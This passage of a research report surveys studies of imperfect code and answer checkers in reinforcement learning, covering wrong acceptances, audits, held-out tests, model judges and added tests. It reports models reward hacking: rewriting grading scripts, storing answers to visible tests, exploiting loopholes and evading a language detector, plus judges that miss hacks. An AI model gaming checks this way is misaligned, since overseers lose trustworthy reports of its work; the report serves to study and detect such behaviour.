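A check can accept wrong responses or reject correct ones, and studies disagree on which is worse. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026) added random errors of both kinds to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found wrong rejections more damaging. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, the result depended on the model. With random errors at a rate of 50%, OLMo3-7B got 80.0% correct under wrong rejections and 87.4% under wrong acceptances, while Qwen3-1.7B did slightly better under wrong rejections (84.1%) than under wrong acceptances (82.2%).

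Randomly rejecting half of the correct responses and randomly accepting half of the wrong ones shrink the expected advantage of correct responses equally, since J is 0.5 in both cases. But the two errors leave different amounts of usable signal in each group of responses. If a model is right 20% of the time and writes four responses per question, an exact check gives all four a reward of 0 with probability 0.8^4 ≈ 0.41, and the model learns nothing from such a group. Rejecting half of the correct responses raises this probability to 0.9^4 ≈ 0.66. Accepting half of the wrong ones creates more groups with mixed rewards, but many of those rewards go to wrong responses, so the signal is noisier. Which effect is worse depends on the group size and on how often the model is right, and the two experiments need not agree.

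When errors are systematic, wrong acceptances are much more clearly the more harmful kind. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, rejecting correct answers that contained a common formula marker lowered scores by at most half a point, because the models learned to write answers without it. Even a check that rejected every correct answer in English only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. A model can usually avoid a systematic wrong rejection and still be correct, but a model that exploits a systematic wrong acceptance is rewarded without having to be correct. The exception is a check that rejects all correct responses to some prompts, as narrow repository tests sometimes nearly do, because those prompts then provide no useful signal.

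Arunkumar and colleagues also found, on a task other than coding, that optimistic checks, which score responses too high, were more damaging than pessimistic ones. A model had to name the features of a request that made an access-control policy allow or block it. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so the researchers could compute the correct features and score each answer exactly. They trained models of about 4 billion parameters for 150 steps.

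One optimistic check tested only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, so an explanation that named every feature always passed. After training, the model scored 0.940 on this check across 96 held-out cases, but its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. A second run ended with a true score of 0.639. The explanations had become padded with unnecessary features. In one late example, the model cited eight features when three determined the decision. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

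Arunkumar and colleagues measured each check's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counted as half. They multiplied this by the fraction of training steps that changed the model, because a step does nothing when every response in a group has the same reward. Per unit of this product, optimistic checks lowered the true score 2.3 times as much as pessimistic ones. Without that adjustment, the difference in final scores largely disappears. A pessimistic check that misread each cited feature 15% of the time ended at 0.678 and 0.648 in two runs, about as low as the optimistic one. The claim that optimism is worse is therefore about how much damage a check does relative to its mistakes.

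The size of the damage did not replicate either. In the original runs, the optimistic check left the true score 0.218 below that of exact training. In ten further training runs with different software, the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, and seven of the ten losses were more than two standard errors from zero. Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain why the losses were smaller. The optimistic check did 3.2 times as much damage as the pessimistic one in the replication, but the interval for that ratio ran from 1.0 to 10.5. For this task, the evidence supports the direction of the effect fairly well but not its size.

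The scores in this experiment are also graded, so a padded explanation can outrank a better but incomplete one. An all-or-nothing suite of valid tests never ranks a wrong program above a correct one. It can do harm only by giving wrong programs the same score as correct ones, as in the "python" experiment.

### What separates the results

The experiments differ in model, task, algorithm and length of training, so no single comparison isolates the cause of their different outcomes. But the outcomes do correlate with differences in the errors that the checks accepted.

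| Experiment | Accepted error | Does it work on most prompts? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | ordinary bugs that the tests miss | no, each depends on its problem | share of accepted errors about constant |
| Egashira and colleagues, "python" | a word in the response | yes | collapse |
| Egashira and colleagues, near misses | an approximate answer | yes | plateau |
| Helff and colleagues | a list of the given names | yes | plateau |
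| Khalifa and colleagues | edited files | yes | cheating dominant in susceptible models |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | naming most features | yes | true score fell or rose less |

Li and colleagues define universality as the fraction of prompts on which the check accepts the same wrong answer. They suggest that differences in universality may explain why studies of real models disagree. In their small multiplication task, universality accounted for 43% of the variation in how far accepted errors gained on correct answers, compared with 12% for the number of wrong answers the check accepted.

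The suggestion fits the table but remains a hypothesis. Zhang's result differs from the others in at least one other important way. Zhang's training changed the model only slightly, whereas training with Egashira and colleagues' exact check raised the smaller model's correctness from about 20% to 86%. A cleaner test would train one code model separately on two suites that accept the same number of its wrong programs, long enough for it to improve substantially. One suite would miss a different mistake on each problem, and the other the same mistake on every problem.

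The starting model matters too. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python", Llama3.1-8B hardly ever cheated even after fine-tuning on cheats, and a rare phrase associated with wrong answers disappeared. So an error that works on most prompts does harm only if the model writes it often enough for training to reinforce it. The same suite could therefore badly harm one model without affecting another.

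### How far the results apply to large coding models

None of these experiments trained a large model on repository tasks. The largest model that Egashira and colleagues trained was OLMo3-32B, and its learning was delayed, plateaued or collapsed under the same checks as in the smaller models. This is some evidence that the pattern does not depend on model size, but the task was arithmetic and the loopholes were artificial. Zhang used real tests, but MBPP problems need only a few lines of code.

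Helff and colleagues also gave their train puzzles to finished models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family from 2025. There were 250 puzzles in each of four difficulty levels, and a shortcut was a rule that passed the weaker check and failed the stronger one. Dividing the shortcuts by all the rules that passed the weaker check gives the accepted-error share q. For the hardest level it was:

| Model | Puzzles really solved | Shortcuts | q (approximate) |
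|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 1% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 35% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 96% |

Within this family, the more capable model took far fewer shortcuts, perhaps because it could find the real rule more often. In other comparisons, shortcuts were more common with more reasoning or more reinforcement learning. GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Olmo-3 32B took none, while Olmo-3.1 32B, which had the same kind of training but with more reinforcement learning, took 13. Helff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards produces shortcuts, since models without it took none. But they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo models trained with such rewards also took none.

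Tests leave more behaviour unchecked in longer programs. Zhang cites work on coding agents in which the gap between passing the tests and being correct widened by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size, so small problems may understate how much the tests on a real project miss. Larger projects also offer more loopholes that work on any task, because agents can often run commands and edit files. Khalifa and colleagues cite a study by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which an OpenAI reasoning model, trained on coding tasks where it could access the test files, learned to rewrite grading scripts and override the functions that checked its work.

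This suggests treating wrong programs accepted through a loophole, such as an editable test, differently from those accepted because ordinary tests are missing. There is evidence from a large model as well as small ones that a loophole can take over training. Missing tests did little apparent harm in Zhang's experiments, but those were short runs with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. No one in these studies has shown that the same suites would be harmless to a model that trains for much longer, writes much longer programs and is good enough to discover what the suites have in common.

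## Can training data show how many passing programs are wrong?

Training data can show that a policy writes many wrong programs, but it can't show that most of its programs are correct. Valid tests never reject a correct program, so the share of programs that are correct is at most the pass rate. If 20% of a policy's programs pass, at least 80% are wrong. If 99% pass, the share that are correct could still be anywhere from 0 to 99%. To narrow that range, a developer needs information that the reward does not contain, such as further tests or a careful reading of some passing programs. Calculations without a named source are this report's own.

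### One training record, many possible truths

Moya and colleagues prove three limits on what a developer can learn from the training record. They assume the record lacks only information about correctness beyond the test results. It includes every prompt, program and test result, as well as the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients at every step.

Many labellings of programs as correct or wrong fit such a record. When F is empty, a labelling fits if it marks every rejected program wrong, whatever labels it gives the accepted programs. With three accepted programs, 2³ = 8 labellings fit.

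Suppose the leap-year prompt names neither a calendar nor a range of years. To keep the example small, suppose also that the policy never writes program C, and writes A with probability 0.30, B with 0.15 and D with 0.55. The user might have meant any of three things:

| What the user meant | A (full rule) | B (every fourth year) | Correctness | p_H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gregorian calendar, any year | correct | wrong | 0.30 | 0.15 |
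| Julian calendar, any year | wrong | correct | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| years 1901 to 2099 only | correct | correct | 0.45 | 0 |

The tests on 2023, 2024 and 2000 are valid under all three meanings, and the pass rate is 0.45 under each. Suppose there are three training runs, one for each meaning, that use the same random choices. They start from the same policy, so they produce the same programs. The tests give these programs the same rewards, so the algorithm makes the same update, and all three runs start the next step from the same policy. By induction, the three training records are the same at every step.

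Proposition 4.1 shows that a monitor cannot reliably detect from the record alone whether the policy writes accepted errors. The records for the first and third meanings are identical, so an alarm computed from them goes off in both cases, which is a false alarm in the third, or in neither, which is a miss in the first. A randomized alarm does no better, because its detection rate in the first case equals its false-alarm rate in the third.

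Proposition 4.2 shows that knowing that some accepted programs are wrong does not help to identify them. That knowledge rules out the third meaning but leaves the other two, which give A opposite labels. Any method that labels A from the record gives it the same label in both cases, so it is wrong in one. If the method guesses at random, its error probabilities in the two cases add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. The general proof takes any labelling in which some accepted programs are correct and others are wrong, and swaps the label of every accepted program.

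Proposition 4.3 concerns selective control, Moya and colleagues' term for lowering the probability of accepted errors without lowering that of correct programs. Selective control requires making B rarer but not A under the Gregorian meaning, and the reverse under the Julian meaning. A method that uses only the record makes the same update in both cases, so it cannot meet both requirements.

The third limit applies to any penalty computed from the policy and its rewards, including a KL penalty. Moya and colleagues illustrated it with a penalty on the size of the reward gradient, using their contextual bandit with correct, wrongly accepted and failing responses equally likely at the start. They checked how often training was selective, first with the true labels and then with the correct and wrongly accepted labels swapped.

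| Strength of the penalty | Share of time selective, true labels | Share of time selective, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 0% | above 50% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | below 25% | 0% |

A developer who saw only the rewards could not have known which column applied.

These limits mean that no method can be guaranteed to work for every labelling, but a method can still succeed on a particular task. If the prompt says "Gregorian calendar", anyone who knows that calendar can read program B and see that it is wrong about 1900. This knowledge doesn't come from the rewards, and it rules out the Julian labelling. The propositions therefore don't limit how well a person or a model can judge programs by reading them.

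### Held-out tests give a lower bound

The cheapest extra information comes from held-out tests, which play no part in the reward. Run them on the programs that passed the original suite, and let p⁺ be the share of all programs that pass both. If the held-out tests are valid, every program that passes the first suite and fails the second is an accepted error. Therefore

p_H ≥ p − p⁺, and correctness is at most p⁺.

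The original leap-year policy, which includes program C, has a pass rate of 0.50. A held-out test that expects false for 1900 rejects B, so p⁺ is 0.35 and p_H is at least 0.15. The true value of p_H is 0.20, because C is also wrong but returns false for 1900 and passes this test. A second held-out test, on 2020, rejects C and raises the bound to 0.20. The developer cannot tell from the test results that this bound is exact, since a third test might lower the pass rate further.

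Both pass rates must come from the same programs. If a developer compares last week's pass rate on the original suite with this week's on the larger one, any improvement in the policy hides some of the drop caused by the added tests. Using the same programs avoids this problem, although a small sample still gives an uncertain estimate of the policy's true rates.

Such a bound can fall well short. In the AtCoder audit, the five coding agents used by Xie and colleagues found 906 wrong programs between them, but the most successful agent found only 597, or about two-thirds.

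Invalid held-out tests can make the bound too high. In Zhang's experiment, only about half of the failures on the extra tests were real errors, so the fall in the pass rate would have overstated p_H.

### A random audit gives an upper bound

An audit determines whether a passing program is really correct, for example by having an expert read it. Suppose a developer audits 300 passing programs chosen at random and finds no errors. If the accepted-error share (the fraction of passing programs that are wrong) is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)^300. This falls to 5% when q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01, so q is at most about 1% at 95% confidence. In general, n audits with no errors give a limit of about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 audits. If the 300 audits had found three errors, the limit would be about 2.6%.

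Multiplying the upper limit on q by the pass rate gives an upper limit on p_H. If a policy passes 90% of the time and an audit of 300 passing programs finds no wrong ones, p_H is at most about 0.9%, so the policy's correctness is at least about 89%.

A developer can also combine the two methods by auditing only programs that pass the held-out tests. Suppose p = 0.90 and p⁺ = 0.85, and 300 audits of programs that passed both suites find no errors. The held-out tests account for 0.05 of p_H, and the audit limits the rest to about 0.85 × 0.01 = 0.0085. Correctness is then between about 84% and 85%, ignoring sampling error in the two pass rates.

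The limit also assumes that the auditor recognizes every wrong program. If the auditor overlooks half of them, there is still a 5% chance of finding none in 300 when q is about 2%, so the limit doubles. The clean sample that Xie and colleagues reported was a check on their own audit, not on AtCoder's tests. From it they estimated that at most 1.87% of the accepted programs they flagged as wrong were correct. The estimate doesn't limit how many wrong programs the agents missed.

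An audit result applies only to the policy that wrote the programs. Training changes the policy, and a rare error can become more common, as cheating did in the experiments by Khalifa and colleagues. In those experiments, a small audit before reinforcement learning would probably have found no cheating. The χ² bound limits such an increase only while the new policy stays close to the audited one.

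### Held-out tests, model judges and human reviewers

Expert reading is expensive, so developers often ask a language model to judge programs instead. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared such judges with held-out tests and human review in *EvilGenie*. They gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench, in a folder where the agents could read and edit the test files. They held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

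Across the three agents, 14 programs passed the visible tests and failed at least one held-out test. Human reviewers sorted them as follows:

| What the reviewers found | Programs |
|---|---|
| reward hacking, such as stored answers to the visible tests | 7 |
| a heuristic that does not solve the problem in general | 3 |
| an honest attempt that was too slow | 3 |
| an honest attempt that missed an edge case | 1 |

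Gabor and colleagues were looking for cheating, so they treat the last four as false alarms. Khalifa and colleagues also caution that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking. Intent does not matter for estimating p_H. The program that missed an edge case is an accepted error, and the slow ones are too if the time limit is part of the specification. Five of the 14 need more caution because they came from a set of nine problems whose tests contain mistakes or reject some right answers.

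The held-out tests also missed some errors. On the 145 problems with sound tests, 70 of Claude Code's programs passed the visible tests, and 64 of those also passed the held-out tests. Reviewers found that three of those 64 used a heuristic that was not a general solution. If the slow programs count as wrong, at least 9 of the 70 were wrong, and the held-out tests caught 6 of those 9.

Each model judge saw the problem statement and the submitted program and classified the program as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. Codex and Claude Code wrote the 308 programs, 12 of which were examples of reward hacking. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes, GPT-5 raised one false alarm, and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four cases. On the nine problems with faulty tests, GPT-5 missed two cases and raised two false alarms, although most of these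 were debatable.

Gabor and colleagues conclude that the judges were highly effective and that held-out tests added little, but the evidence is thin because it rests on 12 cases. The reviewers also read only the programs that some method had flagged, plus a few others, so a wrong program that every method missed would count as correct. The judges looked for illegitimate methods rather than mistakes, so a program with an honest mistake, like program B, could pass them and still be an accepted error.

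Judges do worse in newer, harder comparisons. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested judges on 517 records of coding sessions, about half of which contained a reward hack. Claude Code wrote the sessions with instructions to make the hacks hard to spot, and three software engineers checked them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a macro F1 score of 45% when it saw one session at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Macro F1 averages how well a judge recognises hacked and clean sessions, and random guessing would score about 50%.

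In the HackBench test from *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), judges must identify which commands in a hacked session did the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol found 69% of those commands on average, but only 55% of the commands it flagged were among them. Four recent models scored between 51 and 53 out of 100 overall.

Agreement between two judges doesn't prove that their verdict is right either. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 93.6% of runs. On a small set of deliberately difficult runs, their shared verdict matched a human label in only 18 of 23 cases. The match would probably be closer on typical runs.

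Judges can find problems that held-out tests miss. In *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), models write programs for graphics processors that should run faster than a reference version. Two judges reviewed 453 programs that had passed a hidden correctness test and appeared faster, and the audit confirmed that six (1.3%) were hacks.

A judge's error rates have to enter any estimate of q. If a judge flags a fraction f of the passing programs, wrongly flags a fraction a of the correct ones and misses a fraction m of the wrong ones, then f = q(1 − m) + (1 − q)a, which gives

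q = (f − a) / (1 − m − a).

Across all the problems, Gabor and colleagues found that GPT-5 missed 16.7% of cases and wrongly flagged 1%. They cite METR, which evaluates AI models and found the same miss rate on its own tasks but 4.6% false alarms. If a judge flags 5% of passing programs, the estimate of q, the share of passing programs that are wrong, would be about 4.9% with the first pair of error rates and about 0.5% with the second. When accepted errors are rare, a few percentage points of false alarms can make the estimate almost useless unless people check the flagged programs.

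### Using audits to correct training

Audits can also provide the information needed for selective control. Once an audit shows that B is wrong, the Julian labelling no longer fits, and a developer can safely lower B's probability. The simplest correction adds to each update a step in the direction that lowers the probability of the audited errors fastest. But the lost probability may go to failing programs, and correct programs may also become less likely if they resemble the errors.

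Moya and colleagues propose the projected audit correction, which removes any part of that step that would change the pass rate. To first order, the rest of the step doesn't change the pass rate. Because the pass rate is p_G + p_H, any probability that the step takes from accepted errors must go to correct programs.

The smallest case, with one program of each type, shows the difference. Let G, H and N have probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 and independent scores. In the order G, H, N, the gradient of the pass rate is (0.04, 0.20, −0.24) and the gradient of p_H is (−0.05, 0.25, −0.20). Subtracting 0.968 times the first from the second leaves (−0.089, 0.056, 0.032), which has a zero inner product with the first. The correction moves the scores the opposite way, so it raises the correct program's score and lowers the other two. At a strength λ of 10, the probabilities change at these rates:

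| Training | Correct program G | Accepted error H | Failing program N |
|---|---|---|---|
| no correction | +0.003 | +0.096 | −0.099 |
| unprojected correction | +0.093 | −0.954 | +0.861 |
| projected correction | +0.124 | −0.025 | −0.099 |

The unprojected correction mostly replaces accepted errors with failing programs. The projected correction keeps the pass rate growing at its old rate but makes the correct program's probability grow faster. It lowers p_H only if λ exceeds about 7.9. Below that, accepted errors still grow, but more slowly.

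Theorem 5.1 of Moya and colleagues states the general result under several assumptions. The audits must cover every accepted error that the policy writes, the verifier must stay fixed and accept every correct program, and training must follow exact gradients. If the correction also stays strong enough throughout training, the accepted-error share obeys

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D / 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt)).

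Here κ measures how much of the correction remains after the projection, and D is an upper bound on how strongly ordinary training pushes towards accepted errors. The effect of the starting share fades, but if that push persists, the guarantee still allows a remaining share of up to D / 4λκ. If the suite also rejects correct programs, as many repository tests do, total correctness can fall even while p_H falls.

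Full coverage is unrealistic, so Moya and colleagues also audited random samples. If each accepted response has a one-in-four chance of an audit, each error found is counted four times. The estimated direction is then right on average but noisier. The method requires every accepted response to have some chance of an audit. In a bandit whose policy was a small neural network, accepted errors stayed common when the audit set was fixed and small.

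They then tested the method on a language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule. If the rule turns 1 into 12 and 2 into 21, 122112 becomes 12 21 21 12 12 21. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. Every prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so a model that copied the hint passed.

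The researchers first fine-tuned the model to solve the task 30% of the time, copy the hint 30% of the time and give failing answers 40% of the time. They then ran Group Relative Policy Optimization for 20 rounds of 16 responses, with and without the corrections. The table shows results on test prompts, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Pass rate | Correctness | p_H |
|---|---|---|---|
| before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
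| ordinary | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| projected correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| unprojected correction, all audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| unprojected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

If all prompts behaved alike, the filter baseline would predict about 44% correctness at a pass rate of 99.4%. Ordinary training ended with correctness far below that, because it favoured the copied hint over the real solution. No one could have detected this shortfall from the pass rate alone, since every method in the table ended at about 99%.

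The audits improved the final result, while the projection only sped up learning. On a separate set of prompts, correctness after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it. The quarter audits used an average of 72 correctness labels per run, compared with about 293 for full auditing.

The task is artificial in ways that probably favour the correction. The prompt supplies a wrong answer that passes, and fine-tuning had taught the model to copy it. Nearly all accepted errors were therefore presumably of one kind, which means that penalising a few copied hints can discourage copying everywhere. The fine-tuned model could already solve the task, and a short program could label answers perfectly. In real code, accepted errors differ between problems, as Zhang's did, and an expert may take a long time to judge one patch. Moya and colleagues leave correction from limited and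 imperfect audits to future work.

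## What does adding tests change?

A developer who finds a wrong program that passes the suite can often add a test using an input on which the program gives the wrong output. If the new test is valid, the larger suite is at least as good as the old one for any fixed policy. But the policy changes during training, and many model-generated tests are invalid. Calculations without a named source are this report's own.

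### Valid tests and a fixed policy

The leap-year suite tests the years 2023, 2024 and 2000. Suppose a developer adds 1900, with an expected output of false, and then 2020, with an expected output of true.

| Suite | Programs that pass | Pass rate | p_H | Correct share of passing programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 2024, 2000 | A, B, C | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| with 1900 (false) | A, C | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.857 |
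| with 1900 (false) and 2020 (true) | A | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |

The policy is the same in every row, so its correctness stays at 0.30 while the pass rate comes down to meet it.

Any valid test works this way. A program passes the larger suite only if it also passes the smaller one, so no program joins G or H. Every correct program passes a valid test, so none leaves G. Adding the test can therefore only move wrong programs from H to N. For every program, the new reward lies between c and the old reward, and the pass rate falls by the policy's probability of writing one of the programs that move.

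Selection improves as well. Best-of-n keeps a correct program with probability (p_G / p) × (1 − (1 − p)^n), which equals

p_G × [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)^(n−1)].

A valid test lowers p without changing p_G, so every term after the first grows. With n = 4, correctness rises from 0.56 to 0.70 after the test on 1900 and to 0.76 after the test on 2020. Reweighting by a factor w gives a correctness of w·p_G / (1 + (w − 1)p), which also grows as p falls. With w = 9, as before, it rises from 0.54 to 0.71 and then to 0.79.

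### A valid test can still make training worse

Policy-gradient training gives no such guarantee, because an update that changes the probability of one program also changes the probability of similar ones. Suppose the policy writes A with probability 0.10, B with 0.35, C with 0.05 and D with 0.50, and that A and B share one score, so the model always writes them in the ratio 2 to 7. If training leaves only A and B, the model has learned the rule about divisibility by 4 but handles centuries correctly only two times in nine.

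With the original suite, A and B both pass. Their shared score rises at a rate of 0.45 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.225, while the score of the lookup table C rises at 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025. The general rule comes to dominate, and correctness rises from 0.10 towards 2/9, or about 0.22.

With the test on 1900 added, B fails, the pass rate is 0.15, and an attempt at the general rule earns 2/9 on average. From the first step, C's score rises faster than the shared score, at 0.05 × 0.85 ≈ 0.043 compared with 0.45 × (0.222 − 0.15) ≈ 0.033. "Always C" is now the only policy with a pass rate of 1, so training moves toward it and correctness falls to 0. Adding the test on 2020 as well rejects C and brings the limit of correctness back to 0.22.

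The example is deliberately extreme, since a real network can learn to tell A from B. The test on 1900 rewards it for learning the difference, while the original suite does not. Whether a stricter test helps depends on whether the model learns the missing rule before it drifts to an easier wrong program that still passes.

### One invalid test

Developers often get the expected output of a new test by running a program that has already passed. If that program is B, they record `true` as the expected output for 1900. A and C then fail and only B passes, as with the faulty suite described earlier. The accepted-error share q rises from 0.4 to 1. Every correct program is now in F, so stricter selection lowers correctness from 0.30 towards 0.

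Adding tests cannot undo the effect of an invalid one, because a program must pass every test. If the developer later adds 1800 with the right output, false, B fails too, and none of the four programs passes. New tests can catch wrong programs that the suite missed, but A will pass again only if the developer corrects or deletes the invalid test.

This risk grows with the number of tests. If each test independently has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting correct programs, a suite of 100 tests has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of containing at least one such test.

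### How many tests does a search need?

Suppose a program gives the wrong output on a fraction θ of the possible inputs, and the developer draws n test inputs at random, independently of the program. Each test misses the error with probability 1 − θ, so the program passes all n with probability (1 − θ)^n. Searching over more candidates makes it more likely that the suite accepts a wrong one. The table assumes 10,000 wrong candidates, each with θ = 0.01, and ten correct ones.

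| Tests | Chance that one wrong program passes | Wrong programs expected to pass | Correct share of passing programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 9,044 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.366 | 3,660 | 0.3% |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 66 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.4 | 96% |

Suppose each test has probability θ of catching a given wrong program, independently of the other tests. Keeping the expected number of passing programs below s, out of M wrong candidates, then requires about ln(M/s) / θ tests. With M = 10,000, s = 0.05 and θ = 0.01, the exact figure is about 1,215. The number depends much more on θ than on M. Ten times as many candidates need only about 230 more tests, while halving θ roughly doubles the total.

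Program B is wrong on three years in every 400 of the Gregorian calendar, so θ = 0.0075, and it passes a suite of 100 random years with probability 0.47. The developer would need about 400 random years to lower that probability to 5%, whereas the single year 1900 always exposes the error. C is wrong on about 24% of years and would almost never pass 100 random ones.

The expected numbers hold even if the candidates resemble each other, but the outcomes are distributed differently. If all 10,000 candidates share one bug, they pass or fail together. With 500 tests, the expected number that pass is still 66, but all of them pass with a probability of about 0.7%, and otherwise none do.

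The formula gives the chance that a program passes tests chosen independently of it, so it doesn't apply to programs fitted to the tests. A lookup table built from the tests, for example, passes all of them however many there are.

A policy can learn to write wrong programs that pass the tests without ever seeing the tests. The suite stays the same throughout training, and each update makes the programs that passed it more common. A wrong program that passes by luck once will pass whenever the policy produces it again, so the 10,000th candidate is no longer independent of the suite.

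Drawing fresh inputs at every step restores some of the independence. With 40 new random years each time, B would pass about 74% of the time and A every time, so B's average reward would be lower. The suite's systematic error would become a random one, the kind that did little harm in the earlier experiments. A table of stored answers would also be useless to the model, but the developer would need a trusted program to supply the outputs.

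Another way to need fewer tests is to aim them at particular programs. Xu and colleagues train a model to write such tests in two stages. At first, the model earns a reward if a known good solution passes its test. Later, a particular wrong program must also fail the test. To choose among N programs, they pool K generated tests and keep the program that passes the most. They prove that the chosen program is wrong with probability at most

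(N − 1) × exp(−K(δ − α)² / 2).

Here α is the probability that the good solution fails a generated test. For each wrong program, there is some probability that it fails a generated test and the good solution passes, and δ is the smallest of these probabilities. The proof assumes that at least one of the N programs is correct, that δ exceeds α, and that the tests are independent once the programs are fixed.

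The bound is much looser than the simpler formula because it allows for invalid tests. For α = 0, δ = 0.01 and the 10,000 wrong candidates above, it takes about 244,000 tests to bring the bound down to 0.05, compared with 1,215 in the direct calculation. The bound is more useful for showing that making tests more discriminating matters more than adding tests, because the margin δ − α is squared.

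Counting passed tests can also compensate for an invalid test. Suppose the suite contains 2023, 2024, 2000 and 2020 with the right outputs, 1900 wrongly recorded as true, and 1800 and 1700 correctly recorded as false. None of the four programs passes all seven tests, so an all-or-nothing reward gives each of them 0. Counting passes gives A six, B and C five each, and D four. A scores highest because the two valid tests of the century rule outnumber the invalid one.

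Proving a program correct against a formal specification covers all inputs, which removes the sampling problem, but the specification can itself be incomplete. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) built specifications for 1,006 contest problems with expert review. They could turn 85% of these into executable checks, and when they ran deliberately wrong outputs against those, 60 specifications accepted at least one. One task asks for the first and last positions of a number in a list, and its specification accepted the answer −9 and −8.

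### Generated tests in practice

Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, measured the gains and losses from adding generated tests. They started with the human submissions in CodeContests and kept those that were labelled correct and still passed the original tests when rerun. For each problem, a model wrote ten programs that each generated 15 test inputs. The researchers kept a set of 15 only if at least two of the correct human solutions gave the same output for every input.

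Of 300 randomly sampled problems, 257 received new tests in this way. The table gives averages over those 257, before any clean-up of the new tests.

| Human solutions that pass | Original tests | With generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| solutions labelled wrong | 8.27% | 2.11% |
| solutions labelled correct | 99.99% | 89.98% |

The share of wrong solutions that passed fell on 120 problems and stayed the same on 137. It rose on none, as expected when tests are only added. The pass rate of the correct solutions fell on 134 problems, stayed the same on 121, and rose on two because running times varied between runs. Where it fell, the median drop was 6.4 percentage points, but the drop exceeded 50 points on 20 problems.

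Some of those drops are justified, because some of the solutions labelled correct were wrong. Chambon and colleagues inspected a smaller set by hand. On one problem, the new tests caught 26 wrong solutions that had been accepted, along with three buggy solutions that had been labelled correct. On another, the generated inputs were so large that 88% of the correct solutions ran out of time. On a third, an input broke the problem's rules and about half of the correct solutions failed. The test results look the same in all three cases, because programs that used to pass now fail.

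If the labels are correct, the new tests made the average suite slightly worse at separating correct from wrong solutions, as measured by Youden's index, which fell from 0.917 to 0.879. But if a policy writes a correct program 30% of the time and the suites accept its programs at these same rates, the correct share of its passing programs would rise from about 84% to 95%, while one correct program in ten would lose its reward. Which effect matters more depends on how the developer uses the suite. When the developer is picking one program out of many, rejecting some correct ones does little harm. In training, rejecting correct programs removes the reward signal altogether on problems where nearly every correct program fails.

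Chambon and colleagues therefore cleaned up the suites. They removed generated tests on which more than 20% of the correct solutions timed out, or more than 40% crashed or gave a different answer, up to a limit for each problem. They also dropped problems that lost more than a quarter of their correct solutions or still accepted more than 5% of the wrong ones. This left 3,061 of the 3,928 problems. They warn that stricter filtering could leave mostly easy problems whose original tests were already adequate. Test generation also failed for some problems that needed it. In a closer look at 50 problems, ten received no new tests, and the original tests for four of those ten accepted more than 5% of the wrong solutions.

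### What training on stronger suites gained

Training a model on a test suite that catches more wrong programs does not necessarily make it write more correct ones. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of building tests by training Qwen3-32B separately on each. The paper used about 3,300 problems from CodeContests+ that the model solved in 20% to 90% of its attempts, and limited every suite to about 40 tests per problem.

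Their own method starts with a language model writing many attempts at a problem. The researchers keep the attempts that pass some but not all of the existing tests. They give these faulty programs to the model, which writes tests that each make at least one of them fail. A validator program checks that the inputs obey the problem's rules, and the reference solution supplies the outputs. The researchers then group the tests by which faulty programs they catch and pick tests from every group, so that the suite's 40 tests do not all catch the same kind of mistake.

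The table adds four runs by Chambon and colleagues, who trained each of two models on about 1,000 of their own problems, once with the original tests and once with more correctness tests. All the scores are pass rates on LiveCodeBench, a separate suite whose tests are also incomplete, so the scores only approximate correctness.

| Model | Tests used as the reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | written directly by a language model | 65.75 |
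| Qwen3-32B | HardTests (2025): a model writes input generators | 65.25 |
| Qwen3-32B | CodeContests+ (2025): generators plus validators | 65.41 |
| Qwen3-32B | CodeContests-O (2026): tests revised after running known solutions | 66.21 |
| Qwen3-32B | tests aimed at faulty programs | 67.84 |
| CWM 32B | original tests | 56.4 |
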